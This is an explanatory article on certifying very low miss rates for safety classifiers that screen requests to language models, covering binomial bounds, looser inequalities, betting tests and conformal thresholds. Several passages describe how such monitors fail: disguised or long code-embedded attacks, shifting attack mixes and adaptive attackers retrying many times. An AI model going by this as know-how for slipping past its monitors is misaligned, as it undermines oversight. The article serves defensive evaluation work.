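# Certifying very low miss rates for safety classifiers from few harmful examples

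## What does it mean to certify a classifier's miss rate?

A safety classifier reads an input to an AI system, such as a user's request, and either lets it pass or flags it for blocking, human review or a closer check. Developers use these classifiers to stop language models from helping with cyberattacks, weapons and similar harms. No useful classifier catches every harmful input, so developers need to know its miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs it lets through. Certifying the miss rate means using labelled examples to set an upper limit on it, and stating how often the method gives a limit that is too low. Showing that at most one harmful request in ten thousand gets through takes far more harmful examples than showing that at most one in ten does, and harmful examples are scarce in ordinary traffic.

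### A filter and its two error rates

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a filter for cyberattack requests to Google's language model Gemini. The filter is a probe, a small model that turns the numbers Gemini computes internally while reading a request into a single score. A higher score means that the request is more likely to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags requests that score at or above it.

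A harmful example is an input whose correct label is "should be flagged". For the Gemini filter, cybersecurity experts supplied many of the labels. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the probability that a filter fails to flag a harmful input. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a benign one. On short test prompts, the probe the Google team selected missed 8.58 percent of attacks, which is more than 800 times a target of one miss in ten thousand. It flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71 percent of benign security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach worked.

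Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses and add false alarms. The trivial threshold is so low that the filter flags every input. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) study warning systems for cars and robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They point out that a system that always warns meets any limit on the miss rate but has no practical use. A certified miss rate is therefore useful only if users can tolerate the false-alarm rate that comes with it.

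To set or check a threshold, the developer needs a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. A model may score its training examples more accurately than new ones, so its error rate on training data can be misleadingly low. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, reserve about 500 fresh examples for this purpose in their opening illustration. For the miss rate, the relevant sample size is n, the number of harmful examples in the calibration set.

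### Why only the harmful examples count

The observed miss rate is the fraction of harmful examples that the filter missed, so benign examples do not affect it. On a calibration set with 300 harmful examples and a million benign ones, a filter that flags nothing labels 99.97 percent of the examples correctly but misses every harmful one. Adding another million benign examples would raise its accuracy but leave its miss rate at 100 percent.

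Methods for certifying filters follow this logic. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, certify filters that consist of a general-purpose language model and a written instruction. They compute the limit on missed attacks from malicious examples alone. One of their procedures uses the benign certification examples only after the search for safe instructions has finished, to pick the instruction that lets the most benign requests through. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, do the same for a robot whose filter refuses actions that score above a cut-off, which they set using only held-out unsafe actions. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the general version, which compares a new example only with calibration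 examples that have the same label. Without that restriction, an overall error rate of 5 percent can mean 10 percent in one group and none in another.

Benign examples certify the false-alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses legitimate inputs to control how often a classifier interferes with legitimate email. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0 to 0.8 percent. The share of harmful emails caught also fell, from 93.8 to 87.5 percent, so the miss rate doubled even though the guarantee on false alarms held.

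Developers of production filters often set the false-alarm rate first too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) calibrated several filters to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic. A company can use such figures to estimate how many customers a filter will inconvenience, but they put no upper bound on the miss rate.

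### Why zero observed misses does not certify a miss rate of zero

Suppose a developer chooses a threshold, then runs the filter on 300 new harmful examples, and the filter catches them all. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true miss rate, the share the filter would miss in an endless supply of such inputs, may be higher.

If the 300 examples are drawn independently from the same source, a filter with true miss rate p catches all 300 with probability (1 − p)^300.

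| True miss rate | Expected misses in 300 | Chance of catching all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 97.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 74.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 1.5 | 22.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 6 | 0.2% |

A test with no misses almost rules out a miss rate of 1 in 50, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, since a filter with either rate would probably produce that result.

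To turn the result into a certificate, the developer needs two numbers. The target ε is the highest miss rate the developer will accept, such as 1 in 10,000. The confidence, written 1 − δ, is the probability, over possible draws of the calibration set, that the method does not issue a false certificate. If a hundred developers each drew a calibration set and applied the same method with δ at the customary 5 percent, we would expect at most about five false certificates. The confidence describes the method and is not the probability that a particular filter is safe.

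With δ at 5 percent, the developer can rule out every true miss rate above about 0.99 percent, because such a rate would produce 300 clean results less than 5 percent of the time. The developer can therefore certify a miss rate of at most 1 percent, which is a hundred times the target, and this limit falls only in inverse proportion to n (roughly as 3/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 299 clean trials as the number that brings the limit below 1 percent, and cautions that "a bound is not a measurement". The filter may well miss far fewer than 1 percent of harmful inputs, but 300 examples are too few to show it.

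Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299, and calculates how much a clean result should change our beliefs. Kaur's trials are prompts that try to draw a harmful answer out of a model, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way.

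This problem arose earlier in medicine, with treatments that had so far caused no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal 1983 warning that observing zero events does not mean the risk is zero.

### Checking a threshold and choosing one

The calculation for 300 examples depends on the developer having fixed the threshold before looking at the examples. In this task, called checking, each harmful example is a trial that the filter passes or fails, and the developer calculates the certificate from the number of failures.

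Often the developer would rather use the calibration set to choose the threshold. The number of misses on that set is then no longer straightforward evidence of the miss rate. A developer who sets the threshold at the lowest of the 300 harmful scores will observe no misses, even if the scores are random numbers. Any guarantee has to come from an argument about where the next harmful score is likely to fall among the 300 already seen.

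Luck can also mislead a developer who chooses the best of several filters. Suppose twenty filters each have a true miss rate of 1 percent and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 4.9 percent chance of catching all 300 examples, but the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. A developer who certifies the winner as if it had been the only candidate will therefore usually find one to certify. Jawad and colleagues generate twenty candidate instructions and address this problem by allowing each candidate one twentieth of the total failure probability. Thresholds on a single score are easier to handle than unrelated candidates, because lowering the threshold never turns a catch into a miss.

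The argument for chosen thresholds can rest on exchangeability, a weaker assumption than independence. Examples are exchangeable if every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed archive of harmful requests, even though each draw changes what remains and so makes the draws dependent. In a driving example from Luo and colleagues, several moments from one journey resemble each other and so are not independent, yet any one of them can still be exchangeable with calibration moments from many other journeys. Mootz and colleagues also require that the classifier's score be fixed before anyone sees the calibration examples.

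Methods built on these assumptions are distribution-free, meaning that their guarantees hold for any distribution of scores and depend only on how the examples were sampled. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that such a guarantee holds even when the model fits the data very badly. In the robot filter of Mootz and colleagues, for example, a worse classifier has the same limit on its misses but typically refuses more safe actions.

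There are two kinds of guarantee for a chosen threshold. Under an average guarantee, the miss rate is at most ε when averaged over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Under a high-confidence guarantee, the threshold the developer obtained has a miss rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Mootz and colleagues offer the average guarantee, and Jawad and colleagues offer the high-confidence one.

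### The sampling condition

All of these certificates cover only harmful inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, so they do not apply to new types of attack or to an adversary who adapts to the filter.

The condition concerns the mix of harmful inputs. If the number of harmful requests doubles but the mix stays the same, the miss rate does not change. Suppose a filter catches every plainly worded attack and misses a tenth of the disguised ones. If one harmful request in a thousand is disguised, the miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If attackers learn to disguise one harmful request in ten, the miss rate rises to 1 in 100, even though the filter is the same. Jawad and colleagues list a shift in the attack mix, in the user population or in the underlying model as events that can invalidate their certificate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety checks on AI agents that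 use software tools, adds drift within a single session.

A classifier's miss rate can change greatly when its inputs change. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, with a threshold set on short prompts, missed 9.98 percent of attacks in short test prompts. At the same threshold, it missed 87.88 percent when the harmful request was inside a very long prompt full of computer code. Testing more short prompts would have made the first estimate more precise but would not have helped estimate the second miss rate.

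The same thing happens to false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports tests of detectors for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. When thresholds were set to allow 5 percent false alarms on curated benign prompts, the false alarm rate on real users' prompts exceeded 5 percent in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The size of the calibration set did not explain the gap.

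When the new inputs are available, the remedy is to recalibrate on them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a filter for unsupported citations that caught far fewer hard cases than intended when its threshold was set on easy ones. Recalibrating on representative hard cases restored the intended catch rate but also made the filter flag more citations.

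An adaptive adversary is harder to deal with because there is no fixed source to sample from. Even an attacker who only retries has a better chance of getting through. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, an attacker making 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a real attacker can also learn from each refusal. Jawad and colleagues simulated repeated attempts against their filters. One instruction, produced by an ordinary optimiser with no limit on misses, let through 37 percent of attacks in the standard test and 80 percent when the attacker had 40 tries at each. An instruction certified at 10 percent stayed at or below 7 percent through 100 tries, though they class this result as a robustness check outside the certificate.

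## How many caught examples prove that a fixed threshold misses fewer than one in ten thousand?

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold first, then draws harmful examples independently from one source. To certify a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, the developer needs 29,956 examples, and the classifier must catch all of them. Each miss raises the number of examples required, as does a cruder method of computing the upper limit on the miss rate.

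### When the classifier misses nothing

A classifier whose true miss rate is exactly ε catches n random harmful examples in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse one has a smaller chance still. So if the developer issues a certificate only after a clean run, the chance of a false one is never more than (1 − ε)^n, and the developer needs

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

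n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 29,955.8, so 29,956 examples are needed. The count rises to 46,050 at 99 percent confidence and 69,075 at 99.9 percent. Lowering the target miss rate raises the count more steeply. At 95 percent confidence, a target of 1 in 100 takes 299 examples, and Kaur gives 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000, so each tenfold cut in the target requires about ten times as many examples.

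When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, n is about 3/ε. Equivalently, n trials without an event put a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the event's rate. This is the well-known rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to apply it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far, and gave it for samples of more than 30. At n = 30, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent, close to the exact 9.5 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

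| Harmful examples, all caught | Exact 95% limit on the miss rate | Rule of three | Exact limit as a multiple of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 3% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% (1 in 101) | 1% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% (1 in 334) | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% (1 in 3,339) | 0.03% | 3 |
| 29,956 | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) | 0.01% | 1 |

Public test sets for language models are much smaller than the last row requires. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. No misses on that set would support an upper limit of 1 in 701 on the miss rate.

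The confidence interval taught in most introductory courses fails when a sample contains no misses. It takes the observed rate and adds a margin proportional to the square root of (observed rate) × (1 − observed rate) / n. When the observed rate is zero, the margin is also zero, so the upper limit is zero for any sample size. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for clinical researchers, warns that the common approximations cannot be applied when no adverse events occur, and adds that such studies often report no interval at all.

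The limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate of the miss rate. If two classifiers each catch everything, one on 300 examples and the other on 30,000, their limits are 1 percent and 0.01 percent, but the hundredfold gap reflects only the sample sizes. Using these limits as estimates in a cost calculation could lead someone to reject the better classifier. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that using upper 95 percent bounds to be conservative may backfire when the bounds enter further predictions or decisions. The paper recommends stating a full probability distribution for the unknown rate instead. Unlike the count of 29,956, this requires the analyst to assume something about the rate before seeing the data.

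The count does require independent trials, and collections of harmful examples often fall short of this. People who attack a system to find its weaknesses tend to write many variants of one idea, and a classifier that catches one variant will probably catch the others. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics. If examples come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, then n examples carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten examples to a cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the developer would need about 57,000 examples rather than 29,956. The correction is approximate, and Kaur advises developers to report the exact limit calculated from the raw counts alongside a second limit from a model of the clustering. In the extreme case, where an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts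 each to the reply before it, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial.

### When the classifier misses a few

A rule that one miss in 30,000 sinks the certificate is harsh, and the developer can plan for misses at the price of a larger sample. Suppose the classifier misses k of n harmful examples. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which dates from 1934, is the miss rate U at which k or fewer misses would have probability exactly δ:

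Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ,

where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which i of the n examples are the missed ones. At any rate above U, a result this good would be less likely than δ. With k = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − U)^n, and the formula reduces to the zero-miss calculation.

Software usually computes the same limit from a Beta distribution, which is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. U is the value that a Beta(k + 1, n − k) variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. If n random numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the number that fall below U has the same binomial distribution as the number of misses at miss rate U. At most k fall below U exactly when the (k + 1)-th smallest is at least U, and the (k + 1)-th smallest has the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The binomial sum therefore equals the upper tail of the Beta distribution, so both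 methods give the same limit.

Setting U to 1 in 10,000 and solving for n gives the sample a developer needs for each number of permitted misses.

| Misses permitted | Harmful examples needed | Highest observed miss rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 0 |
| 1 | 47,437 | 1 in 47,437 |
| 2 | 62,956 | 1 in 31,478 |
| 5 | 105,128 | 1 in 21,026 |
| 10 | 169,619 | 1 in 16,962 |

Allowing one miss requires about 17,500 more examples, and allowing a second requires about another 15,500. Even with ten misses allowed, the observed miss rate must be well below one in ten thousand.

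The developer must pick a row before testing begins. Suppose the developer tests 29,956 examples, finds one miss, and then tests another 17,481 to qualify under the second row. If the true miss rate is 1 in 10,000, the first test passes 5.0 percent of the time and the extension leads to a pass in another 2.6 percent of cases, so the risk of a false certificate is about 7.6 percent. Each further extension would raise that risk.

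*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) gives the standard definition of an exact interval as one that contains the true rate with at least the promised probability, whatever the true rate is. The probability can be higher than promised because misses come in whole numbers, so the limit can take only certain values. With 300 examples, the lowest possible limits are 0.99 percent (no misses), 1.57 percent (one miss) and 2.08 percent (two). If the true miss rate is 0.9 percent, every possible limit is above it, so the risk of a limit below the true rate is zero rather than 5 percent. If the true rate is just above 0.99 percent, the risk is almost 5 percent. The risk falls to 0.9 percent as the true rate approaches 1.57 percent, then jumps back to 5 percent because a single miss now also gives a limit that is too low.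 The method is conservative because its actual risk reaches δ at only a few true rates and is lower everywhere else.

For the running target of 1 in 10,000, the number of wasted examples depends on the sample size. A developer with 29,956 examples wastes almost none. A developer with 40,000 still cannot certify the target after a single miss, because allowing one miss requires 47,437 examples. If the classifier catches all 40,000, the additional 10,000 examples lower the limit to 0.75 in 10,000. But if the developer only wanted to certify 1 in 10,000, they have cut the risk of a false certificate to 1.8 percent when 5 percent would have been enough.

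Coppola and Mazo spend most of their paper warning about a different method, conformal prediction, which uses past cases to produce a set of outcomes likely to contain the next one. Some researchers in control engineering had tried to use it to certify a system's failure rate. Coppola and Mazo illustrate the problem with two test runs, each of which either fails or succeeds. At the setting they examine, the method predicts "no failure" unless both runs failed, in which case it predicts "failure or no failure", which cannot be wrong. If the system fails more often than the engineer can tolerate, only the second prediction reaches the required accuracy, and the theorem behind the method holds because that prediction occurs often enough. An engineer who sees one failure and one success gets the prediction "no failure" but has learned no upper limit on the failure rate. Binomial limits answer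 the question directly when the data are passes and failures at a fixed threshold. Conformal methods are useful when the developer uses the scores themselves to set the threshold.

### What looser bounds cost

Much of the machine-learning literature on certified error rates uses general inequalities instead of the binomial calculation. These inequalities apply to any loss between 0 and 1, including partial credit, and at ordinary error rates they require a moderate number of extra examples. At 1 in 10,000, choosing between them and the binomial calculation can matter more than any other decision the developer makes.

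Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit at the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). For a given δ, this margin depends only on n, because it has to cover the most variable case, a loss that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The margin is therefore just as wide for a loss that is almost always 0, even though that loss varies far less. To bring the margin down to ε, the developer needs ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) examples, or about 150 million. This count grows as 1/ε² and the exact count as 1/ε, so at this target Hoeffding's inequality requires 5,000 times as many examples.

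The empirical Bernstein bound replaces the worst-case variance with the sample variance. If the classifier catches every example, the sample variance is zero and the square-root term disappears, leaving only a correction of 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)). That falls to 1 in 10,000 at about 86,000 examples.

Betting tests are a newer method. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each example, at odds that would be fair if the miss rate were exactly ε. With a bet of size κ, each catch multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1 + κε and each miss multiplies it by 1 − κ(1 − ε). If the true miss rate is ε or higher, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. If the wealth does reach 1/δ, which is 20 when δ is 5 percent, the developer can therefore certify that the miss rate is below ε.

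The number of examples depends on how large a bet the rules allow. With κ capped at 0.5, each catch multiplies wealth by 1.00005, and it takes 59,917 catches in a row to reach 20. The largest bet that cannot push wealth below zero is κ = 1/(1 − ε). Each catch then multiplies wealth by

1 + ε/(1 − ε) = 1/(1 − ε),

so after n catches the wealth is (1 − ε)^(−n). It reaches 1/δ exactly when (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which is the zero-miss condition again, and the count is again 29,956. The uncapped betting test and the exact binomial test are the same test as long as nothing is missed.

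At the first miss, a sceptic who bets the maximum loses all the money, while one who makes the capped bet loses half and can win it back with about 13,900 further catches. The cap doubles the number of catches needed when there are no misses, but it lets the developer carry on after a miss, or stop early, without the inflated error that comes from extending a binomial test.

| Method | Examples needed with no misses | Examples needed with one miss |
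|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | about 150 million | about 150 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 86,000 | about 123,000 |
| Betting, constant bet of 0.5 | about 60,000 | about 74,000 |
| Betting, maximum bet | 29,956 | cannot pass |
| Exact binomial | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared several such bounds on real data. The tasks were to extract names from text, fill in structured records, answer factual questions and answer multiple-choice questions. The system gives the model's answer only if a reliability score clears a cut-off, and the certificate limits the average error among the answers given. The comparison covered 716 configurations, drawn from six language models, eight datasets, up to six scores and four error targets between 5 and 20 percent, all with δ at 10 percent. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 configurations,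 empirical Bernstein certified 72, and a betting test with bets capped at 0.5 certified 80. The stronger methods certified every configuration that a weaker one did. Betting had the largest advantage when data were scarce. With a tenth of the data set aside for calibration, Hoeffding certified 1.1 percent of configurations, empirical Bernstein 1.9 percent and betting 4.2 percent.

These gaps are modest because the targets are loose. At the strictest target, 5 percent, an error-free sample would need to contain 600 examples under the version of Hoeffding's inequality that Kotte uses, 141 under empirical Bernstein, 95 under the capped betting test and 45 under the exact binomial. The worst method needs 13 times as many examples as the best at that target, compared with several thousand times as many at 1 in 10,000. When Kotte relaxed the target to 25 percent or more, Hoeffding's inequality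 overtook empirical Bernstein because Bernstein's fixed correction had become the larger burden. At a 30 percent target, the counts were 42 for Hoeffding, 41 for betting and 35 for Bernstein, out of 179. This reversal doesn't matter for certifying safety classifiers at very low miss rates.

A fourth method, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, combines two sharper inequalities and certified 94 of the 716 configurations, more than any of the other three. If the classifier misses none of the examples, one of the bound's two parts reduces to (1 − ε)^n, so it too would need 29,956 examples for the running target. With one miss, it would need about 57,400, compared with 47,437 for the exact method. Kotte kept the three looser bounds as the main results because the configurations they certified in the main run all met their targets on the test data. Over five reruns with different data splits, 6 of the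 479 configurations that Hoeffding–Bentkus certified failed to meet their targets, or 1.25 percent, which is far below the 10 percent the method allows. A developer who accepts a 10 percent risk therefore has little reason to choose the looser bounds, which certify fewer configurations.

Kotte had a good reason to use general bounds, since a model that finds some of the names in a passage has earned partial credit. A safety classifier at a fixed threshold either flags a harmful input or does not. The loss is always 0 or 1, the binomial distribution describes it exactly, and there is nothing to gain from a looser bound except the freedom to stop at any time. (Whether some cleverer distribution-free method could beat the exact count is a separate matter.)

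### How good must a classifier be to pass?

The calculations so far limit the chance of certifying a bad classifier, but they don't show how often a good one will pass. A classifier with true miss rate p passes the zero-miss test with probability (1 − p)^29,956. If p is 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the certificate allows, that probability is 5 percent, so a classifier that only just meets the target fails 19 times out of 20.

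| True miss rate | No misses in 29,956 | At most 1 in 47,437 | At most 2 in 62,956 | At most 5 in 105,128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 57% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 41% | 58% | 71% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |

A classifier has an even chance of passing the zero-miss test if it misses about 1 in 43,000 harmful examples. For a 90 percent chance, it can miss no more than about 1 in 284,000, a rate 28 times lower than the one the developer wants to certify. Failing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier's miss rate is above the target. A classifier that misses 3 in 100,000, well below the target rate, still fails 59 percent of the time.

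The right-hand columns show the benefit of a larger sample. At a true miss rate of 3 in 100,000, permitting five misses instead of none raises the chance of passing from 41 to 90 percent, but requires three and a half times as many harmful examples. Whether that is worth the expense depends on what the developer already suspects about the true rate. If the rate is around 1 in 100,000, the 47,437-example test is probably the sensible choice, since the classifier would pass it 92 percent of the time and larger tests add little. If the rate is around 1 in 20,000, even a test with 105,128 examples gives not much better than even odds of passing, and the money may be better spent on improving the classifier. A small pilot can identify the classifiers least likely to pass before the developer runs the full test. For instance, the Gemini probe that missed 8.58 percent of attacks would catch 100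 in a row only about once in 8,000 tries.

### How many of the certificates issued are false?

With δ at 5 percent, at most 5 percent of attempts end in a false certificate. The share of issued certificates that are false can be much higher, because many attempts end with no certificate.

Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured both in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their method selects training data for simulated robots. It scores recorded runs for safety, keeps those above a cut-off, and uses 200 labelled runs to certify that at most 25 percent of the kept runs are unsafe, with δ at 10 percent. If no cut-off passes, it issues no certificate. The simulator could label every run, so they knew which certificates were true. They repeated the draw of 200 labels 2,000 times for each task and for each of three trained versions of the scoring model.

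| Robot task | Draws that produced a certificate | Draws that produced a false certificate | Certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The third column stays below 10 percent for every task, so the guarantee held. But a fifth of the HalfCheetah certificates and all 283 PointGoal2 certificates were false. On PointGoal2, even the selections that looked safest contained too many unsafe runs, so only draws that happened to include unusually few of them led to a certificate.

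The fraction of certificates that are false is at most δ divided by the probability of getting a certificate. For HalfCheetah this bound is 0.10/0.24, or 42 percent, and the measured fraction is 20 percent. For PointGoal2 the bound is more than 100 percent, so it gives no information. Haroon and Fleming propose reporting the bound with each certificate, estimating the probability of certification from the same 200 labels. In their tests, the reported bound was correct in all 24 cases where at least a tenth of draws produced a certificate. It was too low in 15 of the 16 cases where certificates were rarer, which is when a user most needs the warning.

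That remedy does not work for very low miss rates. After a run of 29,956 examples with no misses, the data are about as consistent with a classifier that had a 20 percent chance of passing as with one that had a 90 percent chance, so the developer cannot tell from the run how lucky the result was.

For one classifier at one fixed threshold, certificates are either all true or all false, depending on whether its true miss rate is within the target. The share that are false matters more to a regulator or buyer who sees certificates from many developers. Suppose 1,000 classifiers take the zero-miss test, of which 100 miss 1 in 100,000 and the other 900 miss 1.1 in 10,000, slightly above the target. About 74 of the 100 pass, as do about 33 of the 900. Roughly 31 percent of the certificates are then false, although every developer used 95 percent confidence correctly.

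How much this matters depends on how far the failing classifiers exceed the target. In this example, the falsely certified classifiers miss only a tenth more than the target allows, which few users would notice. If the 900 missed 3 in 10,000 instead, each would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing, and hardly any certificates would be false. Requiring no misses in a test of this length screens out classifiers far over the target very well, but those just over it rather poorly. A regulator who cares about the borderline cases can ask for 99 percent confidence, which takes 46,050 examples per test. The share of false certificates in the first example then falls from 31 to about 8 percent, but the good classifiers pass 63 percent of the time instead of 74.

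## Why does a conformal threshold move in steps, and when does it flag everything?

A developer can also use the n harmful calibration examples to choose the threshold. In the standard method, split conformal prediction, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the examples' scores, and the filter then misses a new harmful input with probability at most k/(n + 1). Because k is a whole number, the threshold moves in steps. For a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, k stays at zero until the developer has 9,999 harmful examples. Until then, the only valid threshold is one that flags every input.

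### Placing the threshold by rank

The developer starts with a finished classifier and n harmful examples that played no part in its training, then works through four steps.

1. Score the n harmful examples.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.
4. Place the threshold at the k-th lowest score or, if k is zero, below every possible score.

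The filter flags inputs at or above the threshold, so if no scores tie it misses k − 1 of the calibration examples.

The bound holds because of how a new harmful input ranks by score when it is added to the n calibration examples. If the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new input is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest score) to n + 1. The filter misses it only if it scores below the k-th lowest calibration score, which happens exactly when its rank is k or less. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at most ε because step 3 rounds down. If some scores tie and each tie is broken at random, a miss still requires a rank of k or less, so its probability is at most k/(n + 1).

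With 19 harmful examples and a target of 5 percent, ε(n + 1) = 0.05 × 20 = 1, so k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score, say 0.34. The filter misses a new harmful input only if that input scores lowest of the 20, and the probability of this is exactly 5 percent. With 18 examples, 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 rounds down to zero, so the filter has to flag everything. With 38, the product is 1.95, so the threshold is still the lowest score and the miss probability is 1/39, or 2.6 percent. The 39th example raises k to 2. These guarantees are averages over possible sets of examples, so the threshold from one particular set of 19 may well miss more than 5 percent of harmful inputs.

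Choosing the highest threshold whose observed miss rate meets the target, without the n + 1, can leave the average miss rate above the target. With 20 examples and a 5 percent target, this rule permits one observed miss, so the threshold goes at the second-lowest score and the average miss rate is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that the conformal method is equivalent to this rule with a stricter target, ε − (1 − ε)/n. With 1,000 calibration points, the correction is tiny at ordinary error rates. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a target of 10 percent becomes 9.91 percent. But with the same number of points, a target of 1 in 10,000 becomes about minus 9 in 10,000, which no observed miss rate can meet.

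### Ranking among harmful examples only

The result bounds the miss rate because the proof compares a new harmful input only with other harmful inputs. If the ranking covered all traffic, of which 1 in 1,000 inputs is harmful, the filter could miss a tenth of harmful inputs and still meet an overall error limit of 1 in 10,000.

Vovk's rule of comparing only examples with the same label, called label-conditional ranking, prevents this. For each new input, the developer computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the input is harmful:

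p = (number of harmful calibration examples that score no higher + 1) / (n + 1).

The filter flags the input if p is greater than ε. This gives exactly the same decisions as a threshold at the k-th lowest score. The rule doesn't require the new input's true label, because the bound applies if the input is harmful, and a benign input doesn't affect the miss rate.

Each label has its own ranking, so the developer can set a different error limit for each. Vovk's example is spam detection, where losing a genuine email usually does much more harm than letting spam through. The developer of a safety filter might limit misses to 1 in 10,000 and false alarms to 1 in 100, using separate harmful and benign calibration examples. This produces a miss threshold and a false-alarm threshold. If the miss threshold is lower, the system could pass everything below it, block everything above the false-alarm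 threshold, and send the inputs in between to human reviewers. The miss guarantee covers only what the system passes without review, so the reviewers would have to catch the harmful inputs sent to them.

### The steps at one in ten thousand

| Harmful examples (n) | Rank k | Calibration examples missed | Bound on the average miss rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 (flags everything) | 0 |
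| 9,998 | 0 | 0 (flags everything) | 0 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 19,998 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 19,999 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 29,998 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 99,999 | 10 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 109,998 | 10 | 9 | 0.91 |

With the 9,999th harmful example, the filter stops flagging all traffic and flags only inputs that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring harmful example. Whether the filter is then usable depends on the classifier. If half of benign inputs score above that example, the false-alarm rate is 50 percent.

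From 9,999 to 19,998 examples, k stays at 1 and the bound falls from 1 to 0.5 in 10,000. The developer asked for 1 in 10,000, so by the end of the step half of the allowed misses go unused. While k is 1, the threshold is the lowest score seen so far, and another harmful example can lower it but never raise it. A developer who goes from 9,999 to 15,000 examples will therefore have at least as many false alarms as before. At 19,999 examples, k rises to 2 and the threshold moves up to the second-lowest score. The unused share shrinks as k grows, and just before k rises from 10 to 11 the bound is still 91 percent of the target.

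The minimum of 9,999 examples is about a third of the 29,956 needed to certify a fixed threshold at 95 percent confidence. It is smaller because the conformal guarantee bounds the miss rate on average rather than with high confidence.

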